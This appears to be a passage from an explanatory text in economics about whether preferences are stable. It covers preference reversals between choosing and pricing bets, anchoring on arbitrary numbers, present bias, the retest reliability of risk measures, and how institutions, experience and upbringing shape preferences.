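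A theory about skill is also easier to test when researchers can measure or change the skill directly. An experimenter could teach one group to follow jazz harmony, then play the same records to that group and an untaught group. The two groups should behave differently afterwards if skill is what matters, and alike if people simply come to like what they hear often.

### Whether Ruth is better off

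Even if the model predicts Ruth's listening perfectly, it may not show whether she has gained. At a skill of 1, her four hours of music are worth 8 hours of her time, for a net benefit of 4. At a skill of 2, her eight hours are worth 16, for a net benefit of 8. Stigler and Becker's description implies that her new skill has made her better off. But if we say that her tastes have changed, her utilities before and after have no common scale, so we can't subtract one from the other. We can't determine which description to use from how long she chooses to listen.

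Whether Ruth gains from skill also depends on its other effects. Suppose that a better ear makes the music in shops and cafés irritating, which takes away 5 hours' worth of pleasure for each unit of skill. Her net benefit then falls from −1 to −2 as her skill doubles. If she ignored the effect of listening on her future skill, she would still listen for four hours at the lower skill and eight at the higher one, because her current irritation doesn't depend on how long she listens. An economist who saw only her listening would think that she had gained.

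### New information and new desires

Becker's thesis is easiest to defend when people change their choices because they have learned something. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) asks how much that explanation can account for and compares three models that hold different things fixed.

In *classical conditioning* (a term from probability theory here, not psychology), only a person's information changes. Suppose Ruth learns that the cook at the Thai restaurant has left. The value she now puts on eating there should equal the value she used to put on eating there without that cook. If we had asked her for that earlier value beforehand, we could check whether the news explains her new ranking. *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows her prior beliefs to change. She might become less confident in the restaurant without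 learning any fact she could name. In both models her fundamental desires stay fixed, as Becker's thesis requires. Bradley's third model, *generalised conditioning*, lets them change too. Ruth might stop caring about spicy food even though her beliefs stay the same.

The third model can explain more behaviour than the other two, but it needs some limit on when desires can change, or Michael and Becker's objection will apply to it. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's approach is unrealistic and disregards information within a person's own preferences, such as where their ranking is incomplete.

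People may also have to learn about their own tastes. The economist James Mirrlees gave the example of visiting the Taj Mahal. Someone who has never been there can have firm preferences without knowing what the visit will be like. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott developed this idea as the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. Its supporters hold that people with enough practice, feedback and reason to care will eventually make choices that reveal stable and consistent preferences. On this view, early inconsistencies are mistakes people make while finding out what they want.

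Jacobs reviews mixed evidence. In some experiments, people violated the axioms less often after practice or feedback. In others, people kept violating them even though the tasks were simple or they had time to reconsider. Jacobs also points out that nobody can refute the hypothesis unless its supporters state how much practice is enough.

Even when practice makes people more consistent, they may not be discovering preferences they already had. Participants in Chen and colleagues' token experiment became more consistent in the second half, but they could have done so by settling on a simple rule, such as always splitting the tokens evenly. A better test would give groups of similar people different first experiences of the same task. If people are discovering existing preferences, the effect of those first experiences should fade with practice. If they are forming preferences as they go, the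 groups may still want different things from each other even after each becomes perfectly consistent.

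## How far measured preferences hold across questions and years

To learn which of two gambles Ruth prefers, an interviewer can ask her to pick one or to say what each is worth to her in dollars. If she already has a ranking, she should favor the same gamble either way. Psychologists call this condition *procedure invariance*. Economists rely on it whenever they use answers to one kind of question to predict answers to another.

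### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people attend to the odds when they choose between bets and to the prize when they price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average:

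| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot.

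No money changed hands in that experiment. In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet, again without real money. In the third, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with only the last answer binding. A roulette wheel set an offer for each bet, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least his price. His price had no effect on the offer, so he had no reason to exaggerate it.

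| Experiment | People | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

(Each figure is a share of the times people chose that bet.)

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. In the first experiment, the average selling price was $3.56 above the bets' average value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safer bets. In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets with varied amounts, larger prizes on the long shot raised its price relative to the safer bet's but didn't make people choose it more often. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

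Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students rated their preference for the safer bet just as strong when they later reversed it as when they didn't. Random mistakes don't explain them either. Suppose each person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and gives the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. Call the shares of the four possible results a (safer bet first both times), b (chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher), c (the reverse) and d (long shot first both times). Then

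ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

a + d − b − c = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the error rates and leaves p(1 − p). In the first experiment a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so a model of true preferences plus errors of this kind doesn't fit the data.

The students did not seem to be changing their minds either. All three times he was asked, one who played for money chose a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. According to the published Lichtenstein and Slovic interview with him, he asked 400 points for the safer bet every time, and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. His prices therefore always ranked the long shot higher, even though he always chose the safer bet. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points,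 swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with no bet to play.

The experimenters explained such inconsistencies to 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three gave in only after seeing how a money pump would work, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

### Attempts to make the reversals go away

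Economists had reason to hope that preference reversals came from careless answers to artificial questions. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to remove the effect with better incentives and procedures, but failed. By their measure, real incentives made reversals more frequent. However, that measure counts only people who chose the safer bet, so it can also rise because fewer or different people choose it.

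In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found that gamblers there also reversed their preferences and used different strategies for choosing and pricing.

Repetition with feedback has been more successful at reducing preference reversals. Collins and James (2015) credit a 1996 experiment by James Cox and Grether with reducing their number. In some such experiments, the two types of reversal became about equally common, which looks more like random error and is what Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict. But most people never price the same gamble repeatedly with feedback.

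In 1987 the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that the random-offer procedure is guaranteed to reveal true prices only for people who satisfy the independence axiom. Someone who violates the axiom in the way Allais described might have a stable, transitive ranking and still appear to reverse it. This could explain some reversals in experiments with real payments, but not those in the first experiment, which used no random offers and had the highest reversal rate.

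### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

An arbitrary number can also change the answer to a single question. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Both answers could lead to a real purchase.

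Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. For a bottle of rare wine, the averages were $12 and $38. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they apparently knew which wine they preferred without knowing what either was worth.

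Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose anything from $5 to $30 seems reasonable to Ruth for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, she could say yes or no to the ordinary wine at that price, and her choice is arbitrary. But if she says yes, then to be consistent she has to value the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the rare one higher still.

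If Ruth remembers her earlier purchases and makes later ones consistent with them, she will pass GARP, and an economist could predict much of what she does next. But if she had started from a different number, she might have had a different utility function.

To rule out the possibility that students were unsure how good the products were, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, so that everyone knew what they would be paid to hear. Before asking for prices, they asked some participants whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The first group then demanded about 40 cents per tone on average, and the second about 60.

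Researchers still dispute how large the effect usually is. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. John List, Maniadis and Fabio Tufano then repeated the experiment with the tone and reported that it failed to replicate. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

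In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) investigated why the results for goods differed so much. Fudenberg and colleagues had used random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers, and had recruited people for a laboratory session instead of running the experiment in class. Yoon and colleagues varied both. They found strong anchoring effects throughout, near the middle of the range of earlier results, and neither difference explained the conflict. The effects did depend on whether the numbers fell within the range of prices that people found plausible.

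Pooling the studies gives a smaller effect than the first ones suggested. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, combines 53 of them and finds a moderate correlation between the arbitrary number and the price, which is weaker when the number is random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers other kinds of judgment as well, finds a large effect overall but a small or absent one when the numbers are random or people have a financial incentive. (The 53 studies of prices showed no clear difference due to incentives.)

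If random numbers work less well, some people may be treating the number as a hint. Ruth might reasonably suppose that someone who asks whether she would pay $60 for a keyboard knows roughly what keyboards cost. The question would then have changed her beliefs rather than her tastes. Even social security numbers don't fully avoid this problem. Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants thought the number was informative. So a meaningless number can probably change what people will pay, but it is unlikely to triple it.

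### What it means to construct a preference

Slovic concluded from preference reversals and similar findings that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, Ruth works out the value of a gamble from whatever the question makes her think of, and being asked for a price makes her think of the prize.

Constructed preferences needn't be random or made from nothing. The student in the interview asked 400 points for the safer bet three times in a row, and the business students agreed almost unanimously about the wines. Construction matters most where a person hasn't already ranked the options. Ruth may have decided long ago that she prefers Thai to pizza, but she has probably never needed to know whether a one-in-three chance of $16 is worth $4 or $6 to her.

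Someone who believes in an underlying ranking can reply that Ruth had one all along and the pricing question distorted it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation seems to support this reply, since adjusting too little from the prize sounds like a mistake. The six students who quickly changed their answers may have agreed, although they may also have wanted to please an increasingly insistent interviewer. Another student said that he used one model for choosing and another for pricing, that neither was really accurate, and that he wouldn't change his answers.

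If people have one ranking and pricing measures it poorly, several better methods should give consistent results, but if people construct an answer to each question, every new method may give a different result. Researchers have compared several methods of measuring attitudes to risk, and have also asked the same people again years later.

### Preferences that depend on the date

Before looking at changes over years, it helps to separate out a kind of change that follows a fixed rule. Suppose a restaurant offers Ruth a dinner tonight that she would value at 100, or a better one next week that she would value at 120. In the usual model of *present bias*, she adds up what she will enjoy at each date as

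u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is today's enjoyment, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the enjoyment in later weeks. δ is an ordinary discount for each week of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything after today. In this example, δ is 1 and β is 0.6, so next week's dinner is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72 to Ruth now. She takes tonight's, which is worth 100.

If the restaurant had offered her the same two dinners a year in advance, the extra discount would have applied to both, because both would have been in the future. The earlier dinner would have been worth 60 and the later one 72, so she would have booked the later one. When the first date arrived, she would have wanted to cancel and eat that night.

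Impatience alone doesn't produce this switch. If β were 1 and Ruth discounted each week by 20%, tonight's dinner would be worth 100 to her and next week's 96. A year ahead, both values would be smaller by the same factor, so she would still prefer the earlier dinner. Even with present bias, Ruth changes her mind here only if β is below 100/120, or about 0.83. With the β of 0.9 that Gruber and Köszegi assumed for smokers, next week's dinner would be worth 108 and she would wait.

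Whether Ruth's preferences are stable depends on how we describe the options. If we describe them by delay, as "tonight" and "a week from tonight", she always prefers the first. If we describe them by calendar date, her ranking reverses as the first date arrives. Her formula never changes, so an economist who knew it could predict the reversal a year ahead.

Present bias is harder to detect than to calculate. An interviewer could ask Ruth on one day to choose between a dinner tonight and one next week, and between dinners 52 and 53 weeks away. If she takes the earlier dinner in the first pair and the later one in the second, she doesn't discount at a constant rate, but she hasn't yet changed her mind. To see whether she does, the interviewer has to return in a year and ask again about the second pair. Even then, she might switch because she has lost her job and could use a free meal sooner,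 rather than because of present bias.

Her willingness to tie her own hands would be better evidence. If Ruth knows that she will give in, she expects a free choice to end in the earlier dinner, which is worth 60 to her a year ahead. She would do better to accept a booking she can't cancel, even for a later dinner worth only 110, because that is worth 66. If she doesn't foresee the problem, she has no reason to bind herself, so a refusal wouldn't show that she has no present bias. (The numbers here stand for enjoyment. Choices between payments of money are less informative, because someone who receives $120 next week can borrow against it and spend it tonight.)

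### Asking the same people again

For longer periods, the best evidence is on risk preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), combine 57 samples from 33 long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. The measures are of three kinds. *Propensity* questions ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in some part of life. *Frequency* questions ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking. *Behavioural* tasks have people choose between lotteries or play a game, often for money. In one popular game, each pump of a simulated balloon earns more but may burst it.

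The basic statistic is the *retest correlation* between people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone's score keeps the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. The correlation can be high even if people changed. For example, it would still be 1 if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

A low retest correlation can mean that people changed or that the measure is noisy. Suppose nobody's attitude to risk changes, but a task adds random error with three times the variance of the real differences between people. Real differences then make up a quarter of the variance in scores, and the retest correlation is 0.25. A researcher with only two rounds of results could easily conclude that most people's preferences had changed.

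More rounds help, because random error lowers the correlation by the same amount however long the gap, while real changes add up. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fit the curve

correlation after t years = R × [1 − C × (1 − Sᵗ)]

R is *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that isn't random error. C is the share of the reliable differences that comes from things that can change, and S is how much of that part persists from one year to the next. Suppose C is 0.5 and S is 0.8. With a reliability of 0.61, the correlation is 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten, and it never falls below about 0.31. With a reliability of 0.25, it starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.14 after ten years. The noisier measure looks much less stable, even though the underlying attitudes change at the same rate.

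The average reliability was 0.61 for propensity questions, 0.60 for frequency questions and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability varied widely around these averages, especially for frequency questions, where it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Retest correlations fell substantially as the time between tests grew, though some stability remained in the long run. They fell less for tasks, where they were already low. Answers to propensity questions were most stable in middle age, and overall were somewhat less stable than measures of personality.

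Attitudes to risk change over the years, but this slow change is not the main reason for the tasks' low scores. The model counts anything that doesn't last until the next survey as "random error", including careless answers, passing moods, and preferences that people construct afresh each time. A reliability of 0.25 could therefore mean that a task measures a stable preference poorly, or that many people have no stable preference to measure.

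Even over a short gap, it can be unclear why a person's choices change. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students choose among lotteries, practise for 24 rounds with real dice, and choose again. In three of the four tasks, the choices showed no systematic shift. But in the two simplest tasks, the correlation between a student's first and last choices was below 0.55, so individual students' choices changed considerably while the group's overall choices stayed roughly the same. The students may have been learning what they liked or been close to indifferent.

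### Whether different measures find the same preference

On the whole, different measures of risk attitude don't agree, though they should if people have one underlying attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between two measures. The average was 0.41 between two propensity questions and 0.20 between two tasks, but 0.15 between a propensity question and a task, and only 0.02 between a frequency question and a task.

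Some of this disagreement is noise, because two noisy measures of the same thing can't agree perfectly. If their errors are independent, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two average tasks this limit is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25, so an observed correlation of 0.20 is close to it. For a task and a propensity question the limit is √(0.25 × 0.61) ≈ 0.39, well above the observed 0.15. This rough calculation from averages suggests that noise explains the disagreement between tasks better than the disagreement between tasks and self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered more whether the two measures were of the same kind and about the same part of life.

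The tasks look worse in a single large experiment. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and repeated the measures with 109 of these people six months later.

| | Propensity questions | Frequency questions | Behavioural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with own score after six months | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
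| Correlation with other measures of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The tasks were more reliable in the study by Frey and colleagues than in the surveys, which allowed for stronger correlations between tasks, but the correlations were weaker. When the researchers ranked participants from most to least daring on each task, people's average ranks were almost what random ranking would have produced. Correcting for noise raised the correlations, but the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

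Compared with someone who maximizes average winnings, 79% of the participants were risk-seeking in a card game, but none were risk-seeking in the balloon game. Across six of the tasks, only 13% were either risk-seeking every time or risk-averse every time. That figure would have been 9% if each person's results had been drawn at random from different people.

The self-reports did have something in common. Frey and colleagues used a statistical model to extract a *general factor*, a single score for each person that reflects what many of the measures share, much as psychologists do for intelligence. People's scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 over six months, higher than almost any single measure. Some of this stability comes from combining many answers, which lets errors cancel out. But averaging can't be the whole reason, because combining several lottery tasks into their own factor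 didn't make the result much more stable.

This is decent evidence that people differ in their general willingness to take risks, and that these differences last for at least six months. But the general factor accounted for only about 19% of the variation across all the measures, and for little or none of the variation in the tasks. Knowing that Ruth is generally daring helps predict what she will say about skiing and smoking, but not whether she will take a particular lottery.

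### Why this is awkward for revealed preference

Questions such as "are you willing to take risks?" give more stable answers than lotteries played for money. Those answers also agree better with other measures and with the risks people report taking in daily life. In Frey and colleagues' experiment, reports of how often people took risks had an average correlation of 0.13 with answers to such questions and 0.03 with choices in tasks such as lotteries. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition would expect the lotteries to be the better measure, since they have usually trusted choices over statements on the grounds that choices have consequences for the person making them.

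Self-reports may have an unfair advantage in these comparisons. Someone who thinks of herself as daring may say so on every questionnaire, whatever she does, and the frequency questions are self-reports too. Frey and colleagues respond by citing research on impulsivity, where people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, while behavioural tasks correlated with those outside descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-image alone therefore can't easily explain the agreement, though friends may just repeat what a person says about herself.

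The better defence of revealed preference is that these tasks are an unusual sample of choices. A player has a few minutes, small stakes and an unfamiliar game, and her result may depend on how well she handles probabilities. When Ruth answers a general question, she can draw on years of remembered choices, so her self-report may contain more information about her behaviour than the behavioural task does. Reports of smoking, which concern real and repeated choices, were the most reliable frequency measure in Bagaïni and colleagues' data. But this is limited evidence of a stable preference for risk, since a smoker may smoke every year because she is addicted.

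Expected utility theory doesn't require a person to be equally willing to take risks in every area of life. Ruth may bet on horses but refuse to ski because she enjoys races and hates the cold, or because she thinks skiing is more dangerous than her friends do. One fixed utility function, together with her beliefs, could produce both choices. Low agreement between people's risk-taking in smoking and in investing is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Low agreement between their choices in lotteries that all pay small sums of money is stronger evidence, because the outcomes are of the same kind and the experimenter often states the odds.

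A strict behaviourist can accept even that by saying Ruth has one preference in the card game and another in the balloon game. This is consistent, but it gives up the main reason for measuring her preference, which is to predict her response to other risks. A bank that asks a customer to choose between lotteries wants to know how she would feel about losing a third of her savings, and so far such choices predict little beyond choices between other lotteries. There is also less evidence than one might expect that questionnaires better predict such outcomes. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies have compared measures of risk preference with records of people's later behaviour, such as their investments, hospital visits or arrests.

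## How institutions, experience and upbringing change preferences

People's attitudes to risk change over the years, but a falling correlation between repeated tests doesn't show why. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argues that economic institutions help shape what people want. Someone who sells to strangers meets different people, on different terms, from someone who works shared land with neighbours, and Bowles thinks the two will come to value different things. If he is right, economists who judge markets by how well they satisfy people's preferences are using a standard that markets helped to produce.

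Bowles names five ways this could happen:

- People see a choice differently when it looks like a market transaction.
- Rewards and punishments can weaken the motives people already had.
- Institutions affect which norms pay. A reputation for honesty is worth more among people who will meet again.
- People carry habits and values from their work into the rest of their lives.
- Institutions affect who brings children up and whom children copy.

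He considers most of these plausible, but admits that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. A change in preferences is hard to prove because behaviour can also change for other reasons. Suppose Ruth stops eating out after she changes jobs. She may earn less (a constraint), have heard that the restaurants near her new office are bad (a belief), or have lost interest in restaurants (a preference).

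Bowles tests whether a preference has changed by checking whether the new behavior carries over to situations unlike the one that produced it. If Ruth stays home even when a friend offers to pay, money probably isn't the reason. The test rules out constraints better than beliefs, because Ruth's constraints change with her situation but she keeps her beliefs.

The evidence on the first channel fails the test. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had people propose how to split $10 with a partner. Proposers offered significantly less when they had won their role in a trivia quiz and the experimenters called the split an "exchange". Bowles thinks the market setting brought out a selfishness the players already had, and he knew of no evidence that such effects outlast the setting. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, concludes from another experiment that a market can itself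 make participants care less about others, though a laboratory result can't show how they behave at home.

The evidence on work is better. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics, and those whose jobs became more active became more active. Because employers changed the jobs, it is less likely that passive people had chosen passive work. But the new jobs may also have differed in hours or pay, which would be a change in constraints rather than in preferences.

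### A fine that increased lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

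| | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The price of being late can't explain this, because lateness doubled when parents had to pay a fine for it and stayed high after the fine ended. Many people conclude that the fine destroyed the parents' sense of obligation to the teachers, but that may not be the right explanation.

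But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's preferences change. The contract gave a closing time but did not specify a penalty for missing it. Suppose a father would gain $5 worth of convenience from coming late, but thinks there is a 2% chance the centre will expel his child, which would cost him $500. The expected cost is $10, so he comes on time. When the centre announces a $2.70 fine, he infers that this is the worst it will do and starts coming late. After the fine ends, he still believes the centre is lenient, so he has even less reason to come on time.

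Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that parents used to see the teacher's extra time as a favour, which they shouldn't abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy. They have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high. They conclude that their data can't refute either explanation. They also mention a third possibility, that lateness sustains itself once it is common because one more late parent makes little difference to a teacher who is already waiting for another child.

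Following the parents to a new day-care centre would help distinguish between two explanations for their lateness. If they had learned only that the first centre's owner was lenient, they should be punctual again with an owner they knew nothing about. If they now saw late collection as something they could buy, they might be late there too.

In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students 60 shekels to take part and then gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Students promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than students who heard nothing about extra pay. Fear of a harsh owner can't explain that result, which gives the second explanation some support. But students might also have taken the tiny payment as a sign that the answers didn't matter much.

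### When incentives displace other motives

When an incentive weakens another reason people had for doing the same thing, economists say it *crowds out* that reason. William Upton tested this in 1974 with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, offering money to only some of them. People who had often given blood before were substantially less likely to donate if he offered them money. Less committed people seemed slightly more likely to donate when offered money, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Paying donors could therefore increase or reduce a blood bank's supply, depending on how much of it comes from regular donors.

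*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveys 50 experimental studies and finds that crowding out is common, though incentives sometimes strengthen people's concern for others. Bowles also cites evidence that close supervision and imposed deadlines can make people enjoy a task less, so the effect isn't specific to money or markets.

People may donate less blood while they are being offered money even if their preferences haven't changed. A regular donor may value giving blood as much as ever but not want to sell it, just as the guest who left the last apple still liked apples. To show a lasting change, researchers have to remove the incentive and see what people do next.

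Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran an experiment in 1995 with groups of five who could contribute to a shared fund. In the standard game, each player earned most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. In a modified game, the experimenters shuffled the payoffs among the players at random, so that contributing everything was best for each player as well as for the group. After eight rounds of either game, all the groups played seven rounds of the standard game. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those that had started with the modified game contributed significantly less in these later rounds, and their members reported thinking less about fairness.

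All the players faced the same incentives in those last seven rounds, so constraints don't explain the difference. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that players of the modified game could do well by following self-interest and got no practice thinking about fairness. Beliefs could still matter, because members of groups that had cooperated at a cost to themselves had more reason to trust one another.

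### Living through a bad stock market

Many Americans who grew up in the Great Depression reportedly avoided shares for the rest of their lives. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) looked for a similar general pattern in American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. For each household, they averaged stock returns over the household head's lifetime, giving more weight to recent years, and compared this average with the household's investments.

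Age and wealth also affect investment, so Malmendier and Nagel controlled for both. They could also use a reversal in the gap in stock ownership between young and old, which would not have happened if people simply became more or less cautious with age. *Experience Effects* (Malmendier, 2016) explains that young households in the early 1980s, who had known mainly the poor returns of the 1970s, were less likely to own stocks than older households, who had also seen the good returns of the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1990s, after a boom that made up a larger part of young people's experience, the young were more likely to own stocks.

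Moving from a bad lifetime experience of stock returns (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th) raised the chance of owning stocks by 14 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of answering "not willing to take any financial risk" by 10 points; overall, 36% of people gave that answer. By the same estimates, the crash of 2008 made a 30-year-old 10 points less likely to own stocks and a 60-year-old 5 points less likely. The effect fades slowly, as the 2008 return makes up 8.9% of the younger person's weighted average of returns a year later and still 2% when that person is 60.

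These results are hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that investors have stable preferences and learn as much from a history book as from living through a crash. But they don't tell us which half of the assumption is wrong. In a standard model, the share of wealth that someone puts in stocks is

expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Suppose Ruth expects stocks to earn 6% a year more than a savings account, the variance of stock returns is 0.04 and her risk aversion is 3. She puts 0.06 ÷ (3 × 0.04), or half her wealth, in stocks. If a crash lowers the extra return she expects to 3%, she invests a quarter. If the crash instead doubles her risk aversion to 6 and doesn't change her expectations, she also invests a quarter.

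Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so beliefs explain at least part of the effect. Even experts seem to overweight their own past. Malmendier reports that members of the committee that sets American interest rates made higher inflation forecasts, and voted for tighter policy more often, if they had lived through higher inflation. In 2016 she still listed "Preferences or Beliefs?" as an open question, and theorists have modelled the effect both ways. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) model investors who learn from the returns they have lived through, while *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* treats people's attitudes to risk as shaped by their exposure to market risk.

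### Two German governments

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system that redistributed income heavily, while West Germans did not. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used this division to test whether an economic system changes what people want from the state. After reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

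East Germans were also poorer on average and stood to gain more from redistribution, so their greater support for it could reflect different constraints rather than different preferences. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2005 that the difference between East and West Germans remained after they controlled for economic incentives. Different beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination in schools as a possible cause, but pupils could have learned either to value equality more or to expect more from state programmes.

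The division of Germany is also an imperfect natural experiment. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before the Second World War, and that a fifth of East Germans, who were not representative of the rest, fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. As an extreme case, suppose half of all East Germans had always favoured a strong state and everyone who left came from the other half. Supporters would then make up 50 of every 80 people who remained, or 62.5%, without anyone having changed their mind. Selective flight might also explain why the difference was largest among older people, since only they had been able to leave before the Wall.

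Events after 1990 are somewhat better evidence that the system itself mattered. East Germans' views moved towards those of West Germans, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the two groups' views would converge completely in one to two generations. That now looks optimistic, because Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed. They also found that young East Germans favoured a stronger state, and attribute this to one generation passing its views on to the next.

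### How parents and neighbours pass on preferences

Bowles compares acquiring preferences to picking up an accent. Children learn from parents, teachers and friends, often without anyone intending it. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a simple model of this, in which parents try to pass on their own trait and a child who doesn't take it up copies someone at random.

Suppose everyone either favours a strong state (trait A) or doesn't (trait B), and each parent has one child. Let q be the share of adults with trait A. Parents with trait A succeed in passing it on with probability d_A, and parents with trait B succeed with probability d_B. A child of an A parent therefore ends up with trait A with probability d_A + (1 − d_A)q, and a child of a B parent with probability (1 − d_B)q. Adding up both groups of children gives the share in the next generation:

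q′ = q[d_A + (1 − d_A)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_B)q = q + q(1 − q)(d_A − d_B)

If q is 0.2, d_A is 0.5 and d_B is 0.3, then 60% of the children of A parents get trait A, as do 14% of the children of B parents. The share of children with trait A is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.232. Nearly half of the children with trait A have parents without it.

If the success rates never changed, trait A would keep spreading until almost everyone had it. For both traits to survive, parents must be better at passing on their trait when it is rare. They have a reason to try harder then, because their child is less likely to pick it up from someone else. If 90% of adults have trait A, an A parent who raises her success rate by 10 percentage points makes her child only 1 point more likely to have the trait. If 20% of adults have it, the same increase makes the child 8 points more likely to have it.

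Suppose d_A is 0.6(1 − q) and d_B is 0.4q. When q is 0.2, A parents succeed 48% of the time and B parents 8%, so trait A spreads. When q is 0.9, the rates are 6% and 36%, so trait A declines. At q = 0.6, both rates are 24% and trait A's share stays constant. However, parents in a minority may not succeed more often, especially if the majority runs the schools, and their trait can then die out.

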